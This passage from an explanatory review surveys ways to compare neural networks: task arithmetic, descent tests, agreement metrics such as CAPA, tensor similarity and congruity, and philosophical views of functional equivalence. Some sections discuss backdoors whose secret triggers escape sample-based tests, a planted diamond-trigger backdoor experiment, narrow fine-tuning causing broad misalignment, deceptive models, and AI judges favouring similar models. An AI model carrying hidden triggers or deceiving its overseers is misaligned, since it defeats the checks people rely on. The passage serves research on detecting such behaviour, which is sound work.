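- subtracting a task vector, to weaken a behaviour
- combining vectors by analogy.

*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) writes the analogy as τ_A + (τ_B − τ_C), where each τ is the change in weights from fine-tuning. Suppose we want a model that judges the tone of restaurant reviews, but we have labels only for film reviews. We could fine-tune one copy of a model on labelled film reviews (A), another on unlabelled restaurant reviews (B) and a third on unlabelled film reviews (C). Subtracting τ_C from τ_B removes much of what they share, such as the style of a review, and leaves mostly the difference between restaurants and films. We then add this difference to τ_A.

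The simplest explanation of why vectors can be added is that small changes have nearly additive effects. If J is now the matrix of derivatives for the outputs we care about, then

f(θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ f(θ₀) + Jτ₁ + Jτ₂

In the one-unit model at (2, 3), adding 0.1 to u raises the slope by 0.3, and adding 0.1 to v raises it by 0.2. Doing both raises it by 0.51, which is close to the sum. With changes of 1 instead of 0.1, the slope rises by 3 and 2 separately, but by 6 when both changes are made.

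This linear approximation doesn't fully describe the effect of real task vectors. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced CLIP models, which match images with text, with their linear approximations around the pretrained weights. Adding task vectors then gave significantly worse performance on the added tasks, so the nonlinear part matters for addition. The linear versions did better when task vectors were subtracted.

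*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) finds that adding two task vectors to a base model produces internal activity that is approximately a combination of the activity of the two separately finetuned models. This is a property of trained models with a common base, and we shouldn't expect it of arbitrary weights.

Task arithmetic gives stronger evidence about behaviour than the distance between weights alone, because it tests the effect of a specific change to the weights. The test is whether adding the change produces a behaviour and subtracting it weakens that behaviour.

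### Tests of common descent

Companies don't always disclose which base model they started from, but we can often tell from the weights. When two models are trained from independent random weights, the order of their hidden units is arbitrary, so unit 1 in one model needn't correspond to unit 1 in the other. If we match the units of a ten-unit layer in two such models by similarity, the chance that every unit matches the one with the same number is about one in 3.6 million. Fine-tuning normally leaves the order unchanged, so a perfect match is strong evidence of common descent.

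*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) applies statistical tests of this kind to 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, whose relationships are publicly documented. Some of the tests compute a result for each of the 32 layers and combine the results into a single p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if the models were independent. The paper also reports a test that distinguished independent from related models in practice in a more general setting.

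A tiny p-value means we can be very confident that the models are related, but it doesn't measure how similar they are. One developer might fine-tune a base model to refuse dangerous requests, and another might fine-tune it to answer them. Both models would pass the test, even though they would respond to dangerous requests in opposite ways. The paper reports the divergence between models' next-token predictions separately.

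Unrelated models can also behave alike, as many models with different architectures did in the previous section. A descent test is mainly useful for checking whether comparing the weights entry by entry makes sense.

### Small updates with large effects

One objection to this is that a tiny update can change a model's behaviour a lot. Nief and colleagues note other researchers' finding that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned.

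Training a small number of weights can be enough for a model to do well on a task. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026), a rank-one adapter had about 676,000 trainable numbers, or 0.09% of the model's size. With this adapter, the model correctly answered all 128 questions on one test of spatial reasoning and 196 to 199 of the 200 on another.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes) and brought a version of Qwen2.5 with eight billion weights to 91% on a set of school maths problems. This worked only with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training on worked examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same performance. The base model probably had most of the necessary skills already, and the update made it use them more reliably.

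Training a small number of values can change many weights. A rank-one adapter adds the matrix baᵀ to a weight matrix, where a and b are vectors. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a and b have 8,192 entries in total, but they can change all 16.8 million weights.

The form of this update explains how it can have a large effect. If the layer receives the vector x, the adapter adds b multiplied by the inner product a·x. So it pushes the output along one direction, by an amount that depends on how strongly one pattern is present in the input. The adapter can change the model's behaviour everywhere if that pattern occurs in every text, but ordinary tests may show no change if the pattern is rare.

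A random update to this layer with the same straight-line size, s, changes the layer's output by about s/64 for any input vector of length 1. The rank-one update changes the output by s when such an input points along a, and by nothing when it is perpendicular to a. The two updates are equally far from the base model, but the rank-one update has about 64 times as large an effect on inputs along a.

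Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that trained adapters concentrate their effect in this way. For adapters of rank below 64, Nief and colleagues recovered most of the trait by keeping only the direction in which each adapter had its strongest effect.

The direction of a weight change matters more for behaviour than its size, so a developer who knows only that fine-tuning moved the weights by 0.1% can't conclude that the old safety tests still apply.

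Knowing an update's direction helps predict its effect, but comparing the directions of two updates can be a poor guide to whether their effects are similar. At weights (2, 3), the updates (1, 0) and (0, 1.5) are perpendicular, yet both raise the one-unit model's slope to 9. At (200, 0.03), the updates (10, 0) and (10, 0.1) have a cosine of 0.99995, yet they give slopes of 6.3 and 27.3. If a new update resembles one that made earlier models deceptive, that is a good reason to test for deception. But a lack of resemblance doesn't show that the model isn't deceptive, because a very different update could have the same effect.

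## How to define functional similarity

Researchers don't agree on what "functional similarity" means. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the standard measures, uses the term for similarity of outputs and calls similarity of internal activity "representational similarity". *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026), an opinion article, counts both as functional and contrasts them with similarity of architecture. The copying networks of Braun's group, which had the same outputs but very different hidden vectors, are functionally identical by the survey's definition but not by the article's.

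There are several ways to define functional similarity, even if we consider only outputs. Under each definition, some models count as similar even though they differ in ways that could matter.

### Accuracy and agreement

Under the weakest definition, two models are similar if they do equally well on a test. Klabunde and colleagues note that this definition is popular because it needs only one number per model. But two models with the same accuracy can disagree on every question. This happens if each answers half of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and is right exactly where the other is wrong.

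We can avoid this by counting disagreements, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. But the maximum disagreement depends on the models' accuracy. Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time can disagree on at most 20% of questions, while two that are each wrong 40% of the time can disagree on up to 80%. A disagreement rate of 10% is therefore half the maximum in the first case but only an eighth in the second. One measure in the survey adjusts for this by placing the observed rate on a scale from the lowest possible rate to the highest.

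Low disagreement between pairs of models also doesn't guarantee low disagreement across a group. Suppose each of ten models differs from the other nine on a different 2% of questions. Any two models disagree on only 4% of questions, but on 20% of questions one model disagrees with the rest.

### Correcting for chance

Accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Suppose two models each answer 90% of two-way questions correctly, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. With only two possible answers, they agree in both cases, so they agree 82% of the time. If the observed agreement is 90%, then

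κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Error consistency is 0 when models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 when they always agree. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) credit the measure to Geirhos and colleagues, who compared image classifiers with people.

Cohen's κ, the measure in the PolyPythias study, uses the same formula but defines chance agreement as how often two models would agree if each answered at random with its usual frequencies. If both models say "yes" half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and an observed agreement of 90% gives a κ of 0.8 instead of the 0.44 given by error consistency. Unlike error consistency, Cohen's κ does not discount the agreement expected from both models often being right. A reported κ is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which version it is.

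Error consistency can also be high when the models have learned none of the same wrong answers but have difficulty with the same questions. Suppose both have learned the answers to the same 80% of a set of two-choice questions and pick independently at random on the rest. Each is right 90% of the time. They agree on all the questions they have learned and on half of the others, which is 90% in total, so κ is again 0.44.

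### Shared mistakes and AI oversight

Goel and colleagues point out two other problems with error consistency. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so two models that are always wrong in different ways get a perfect score. It also ignores the models' confidence. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, the metric counts this as complete disagreement.

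Their alternative, CAPA, works as follows for multiple-choice questions:

1. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, and add up the products. This is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs.
2. Let a and b be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. If there are m options, independent models that spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options would agree with probability c_exp = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(m − 1).
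3. CAPA is (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

For example, with four options and a = b = 0.7, c_exp is 0.52, so an observed agreement of 0.64 gives a CAPA of 0.25.

A model can have a CAPA score of 0 when we compare it with an exact copy of itself, so CAPA doesn't measure how close two functions are. Suppose every question has two options and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. Its observed agreement with the copy is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The expected agreement is also 0.82, so the score is 0. That score makes sense if we want to know whether two models make mistakes together, since answers drawn separately from these probabilities would be wrong independently.

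Goel's group used CAPA to study language models that grade or train one another. In the first experiment, nine models judged whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct, without seeing the right answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Differences in accuracy explain part of this, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored ten percentage points higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Preventing a judge from grading its own answers is therefore not enough to make it impartial.

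The second experiment trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones. The stronger model improved more on tasks where it was less similar to its supervisor. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. The results also suggest that the stronger model learned something new from its supervisor, in addition to drawing on what it already knew. When trained on weak labels, it correctly answered 42% of the questions that its supervisor got right but that it got wrong when trained on correct labels instead. Some of these successes may be luck, because a second model trained on correct labels would probably also get some of these questions right.

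Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on a public leaderboard and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This fits the correlated errors that Kim's group found, though mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the result in both studies. Goel's group says that none of its results establish causation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

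### From the average input to the worst one

Comparing full probability distributions is more demanding than comparing answers. Klabunde and colleagues describe the Jensen–Shannon divergence as a common choice for comparing distributions. It is the mean of the two models' KL divergences from their average distribution. Unlike KL divergence, it doesn't depend on which model comes first. If one model gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.5 each and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.10 in either order.

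Two models can have a small average divergence even if one of them has a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. If the sample doesn't include the trigger, the measured divergence can be zero whatever behaviour the trigger causes.

A small uniform distance would rule this out, but testing a sample of inputs cannot establish it for a large model. Requiring a small distance can also be too strict, since a single image that nobody will ever take can make the distance large. Even when the distance is small, two models can give different final answers if two options are nearly tied.

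People can search for inputs on which models fail, such as adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. One measure in the survey is how often adversarial examples created for each of two models also make the other give a wrong answer. We learn more about unusual inputs this way than from a random sample, but a search that finds no difference doesn't prove that none exists.

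### The same response to changes

Two models can compute the same function and still respond differently to further training. The one-unit model v·max(0, u·x) has slope 6 for positive x both when (u, v) = (2, 3) and when (u, v) = (200, 0.03). Suppose we train each version on one example with input 1 and label 7, taking one gradient descent step on half the squared error with step size 0.01. The first version's weights become (2.03, 3.02), and its slope rises to about 6.13. The second version's weights become (200.0003, 2.03), and its slope rises to about 406.

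Networks that compute the same function can respond differently when units are removed. One network might compute 6·max(0, x) with a single hidden unit, and another with two units that each contribute 3·max(0, x). Removing one unit sets the first network's output to zero but only halves the second's.

A definition stricter than a uniform distance of zero would also require two models to respond alike to interventions on their weights or internal activity. Subliminal learning is a reason to care about this, since the same training data can pass a trait to one model and not to another.

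But we can't require the same response to every intervention. If we allow "add 1 to the first weight", then even (2, 3) and (3, 2) fail, because their slopes become 9 and 8. Only models with identical weights would pass, so a useful definition has to list which interventions count.

Model stitching is an intervention that tests functional similarity. It joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another through a small trained layer. Good performance by the combined model is only weak evidence that the originals work alike if the connecting layer is powerful enough to do much of the computation itself.

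### Does the process have to be the same?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether matching behaviour is enough for two systems to count as functionally the same. On one view, systems have the same function if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, however they produce them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues against a similar view of intelligence and defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it.

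Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Each time its partner speaks, it finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and replies with the next line. For that hour it talks like an intelligent person, but it only looks up its replies. If we agree that the machine isn't intelligent, then intelligence can't consist in behaviour alone.

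One objection to Block's lookup-table machine is that nobody could build it, since even a table for texts of 20 tokens would be impossibly large. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because behaviourists were analysing the concept of intelligence. The table could also cover conversations longer than a human life, which answers the objection that the machine would stop passing as intelligent after an hour.

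In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows this. He compares it to a man who courts someone by reciting poetry that a friend whispers to him. The machine, too, only says what others have told it to say. This argument may save behaviourism in a broad sense, but it doesn't help the view that only inputs and outputs matter, because we can't tell that the man's words are someone else's without knowing where they came from.

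We can define functional similarity without settling what intelligence is. A lookup table that copies a network computes the same mathematical function as the network. But the two respond differently to damage or training, and an explanation of how one works would be false of the other. Much of the dispute about functional similarity is therefore about which of these facts matter for a given purpose.

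The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called the two standards weak and strong equivalence. *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a message in an archived online discussion, explains that weakly equivalent systems have matching inputs and outputs, while strongly equivalent systems run the same program, possibly on different hardware.

For example, one person might add 27 and 16 column by column, and another might count up from 27. Both get 43, so they are weakly equivalent. Dawson (2022), in *What Is Cognitive Psychology*, lists three kinds of evidence that could separate them:

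- **Relative complexity.** Counting takes much longer when the second number is large.
- **Errors.** Someone who forgets to carry gets 33, while someone who miscounts is more likely to get 42 or 44.
- **Intermediate states.** Halfway through, one person has worked out the units and the other has reached 35.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* objects that such evidence can't decide between models of human thought unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state. This is less of a problem for artificial networks, because we can record all their internal activity. It is harder to decide which differences in that activity matter.

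Alignment researchers on online forums have used a Rubik's cube to discuss this. Suppose one person solves the white face first and the yellow face last, and another uses the same method with the colours exchanged. They seem to be doing the same thing in the same way, yet if they start from the same scrambled cube, their cubes may never match until both are solved. If someone instead replaces every clockwise quarter turn with three anticlockwise ones, the cube is in the same state after each replacement as after the original turn. Comparing intermediate states therefore reveals only the second similarity. To see the first, we have to compare what one person does to a cube with what the other does to a recoloured copy.

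The same researchers tried scoring two networks by how much information their layers share. They weren't satisfied with the score, partly because it wasn't highest when they compared a network with itself. A more basic flaw appears when two layers both give a different pattern of activity for every input. Each pattern in one layer then identifies a pattern in the other, so the layers share all their information, however differently they compute it. Another suggestion from these discussions is to match up the parts of two models in a way that explains why their outputs agree. That is closer to what we want, but nobody said exactly what would count as an explanation.

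### Comparing functions through the weights

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) proposes tensor similarity, a measure that compares what two models compute using their weights instead of a sample of their outputs. Unlike ordinary weight distance, it isn't affected by symmetries.

The measure works only for multilinear models, which multiply weighted sums of their inputs together instead of applying an activation function. Their outputs are therefore polynomials. For example, one model might compute (x + y)(x − y) with a single multiplication, and another might compute x·x − y·y with two. We can list the coefficients that each model's weights give to the possible products:

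| Model | x·x | x·y | y·x | y·y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x + y)(x − y) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| x·x − y·y | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The lists differ, but x·y always equals y·x, so only the sum of their coefficients matters. If we replace both coefficients in each list with their average, both lists become (1, 0, 0, −1). Two models of this kind compute the same function exactly when their averaged lists match.

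Tensor similarity is a kind of cosine between these lists. With the weighting that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use, it equals the following for models f and g with one output:

E[f(x)·g(x)] / √(E[f(x)²] · E[g(x)²])

Here E is the average over inputs whose entries come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The researchers can calculate this average exactly, without running the models on any inputs. For deep models, they work through one layer at a time, because the full list would be far too long.

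The similarity score is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other, so two classifiers can score 1 and still give different probabilities. For example, if a classifier's raw outputs are 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", softmax gives "yes" a probability of 0.73. Doubling those outputs raises the probability to 0.88.

The researchers tested the measure by training a house-number classifier to label any image containing a small black diamond as a 9. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary test images was 81%. They then took snapshots of the model from before and after they inserted the backdoor. For each measure, they calculated how much more similar snapshots from the same period were than snapshots from different periods.

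| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Cosine between raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond trigger gave the clearest signal, but someone looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have those images. Tensor similarity did best among the measures that don't require knowing the trigger. However, it shows only that the function changed, which also happens in harmless training.

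A score just below 1 also can't rule out a backdoor, because the measure is still an average, although over random inputs instead of real ones. A score of exactly 1 doesn't mean the models use the same algorithm, as the example with one and two multiplications shows. The measure tests for what Pylyshyn calls weak equivalence.

The main limitation is that the measure applies only to multilinear models, which excludes nearly all leading systems. The largest test in the paper used a two-layer transformer. The researchers argue that multilinear models can perform about as well as standard ones, but if developers don't adopt them, the measure will mostly be useful for research on small models.

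### Comparing sets of implementations

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (ICLR 2026), Sun and Toneva try to test for something closer to strong equivalence. They try to determine whether two models use the same algorithm without having to work out what that algorithm is. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

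Nobody can list all the models that implement an algorithm, so they generate some. They start from a model's circuit, the part of it that drives its behaviour on a task. Changing or removing components outside the circuit gives a variant that should still use the same algorithm. The comparison then goes as follows:

1. Make two variants of each model.
2. Check whether a variant of the first model has representations closer to those of its sibling than to those of a variant of the second model. "Closer" means that a linear map converts one set of representations into the other more accurately.
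3. Do the same for the second model.
4. Repeat many times, and let s be the average number of times per round, from 0 to 2, that the siblings were closer.

The score, called congruity, is 1 − |s − 1|. If both models use the same algorithm, siblings should be closer about half the time, so s and the score are both about 1. If siblings are always closer, s is 2 and the score is 0.

To check the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and turned each program into 100 different transformers. Four of the programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Congruity was high between transformers built from the same program, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. So congruity also reflects how similar different algorithms are.

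They then tested real language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the cross-family pairs scored higher than expected, and the researchers don't know why.

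The score depends heavily on how varied the generated models are. If the variants differ only slightly from the original, siblings will nearly always be closer, so two separately trained models could get a low score even if they use the same algorithm. The score can also be too high. If the first model's variants are nearly alike and lie in the middle of the second model's widely scattered ones, siblings might always be closer for the first model and never for the second. Then s equals 1, a perfect score, although the two groups are easy to tell apart. The method also requires someone to find the circuit first, which is a large part of the work of explaining a model.

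### Is identity only a convention?

In the ICML position paper *Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property*, Glukhov (2026) doubts that trained models have any natural criterion of identity. Glukhov argues that tests can show that two models differ but never that they are the same, because the models might differ on an untested input. Comparing weights doesn't settle the matter either, because symmetries allow many different sets of weights to compute the same function. People who treat two trained systems as the same model therefore rely on a standard of sameness that they rarely state.

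The definition of "the same model" matters in practice because, as Glukhov notes, the EU's AI Act requires companies to identify their AI systems. A company that rounds a model's weights to save memory may consider it the same model because its test results are within some tolerance, while someone who compares the weights would call it a new one. Glukhov wants researchers, companies and regulators to say which standard they are using. If they use behaviour, they should give the inputs and the tolerance. If they use structure, they should say which differences in weights they ignore, and if they use the training process, when two runs count as the same.

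The recommendation is sensible, but the argument about weights is overstated. Two models with the same architecture and exactly the same weights compute the same function, and a company can check this by comparing files. This criterion is too strict for most purposes, but we can loosen it to ignore symmetries, as Glukhov allows. Even if identity is a convention, the purpose of the comparison determines which definitions work.

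### Choosing a definition for a purpose

A developer who wants to replace one model with another should measure how often they disagree on the inputs that users send. Equal accuracy isn't enough, because two models that are both 90% accurate can disagree on 20% of questions, and on half of those the old model would be right and the new one wrong. If a rare mistake could be disastrous, the developer also needs to search for it directly. If the developer plans to fine-tune the replacement, it makes sense to check how both models respond to the same training.

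Chance-corrected agreement is the right kind of measure for counting independent opinions, because the count depends on whether the models make mistakes together. If two models are each 90% accurate on two-way questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions. With an error consistency of 0.44, both are wrong on 5%, so the second model is right on only half of the questions the first gets wrong, instead of nine-tenths. The effect is the same whether the shared errors come from a common misconception or from some questions being harder for both models.

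Forecasting behaviour on new inputs is harder, because training leaves much of that behaviour underspecified. Checking agreement on more ordinary examples helps little, so it is better to choose inputs on which plausible strategies would give different answers, as HANS did to detect models that rely on words shared between two sentences. If two models still agree when we vary the features that each strategy depends on, we have some reason to expect them to agree on other inputs that vary in the same ways. Evidence that they use the same algorithm would strengthen the forecast, but only for the kind of task tested.

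An explanation of one model applies to another only if both use the same algorithm, at the level of detail that the explanation uses. For example, "It sorts the list and then checks it" is true of all four of Sun and Toneva's sorting programs, but "It sorts the list from smallest to largest" is false of any that sort in descending order, even if they give the same answer as the others for every list.
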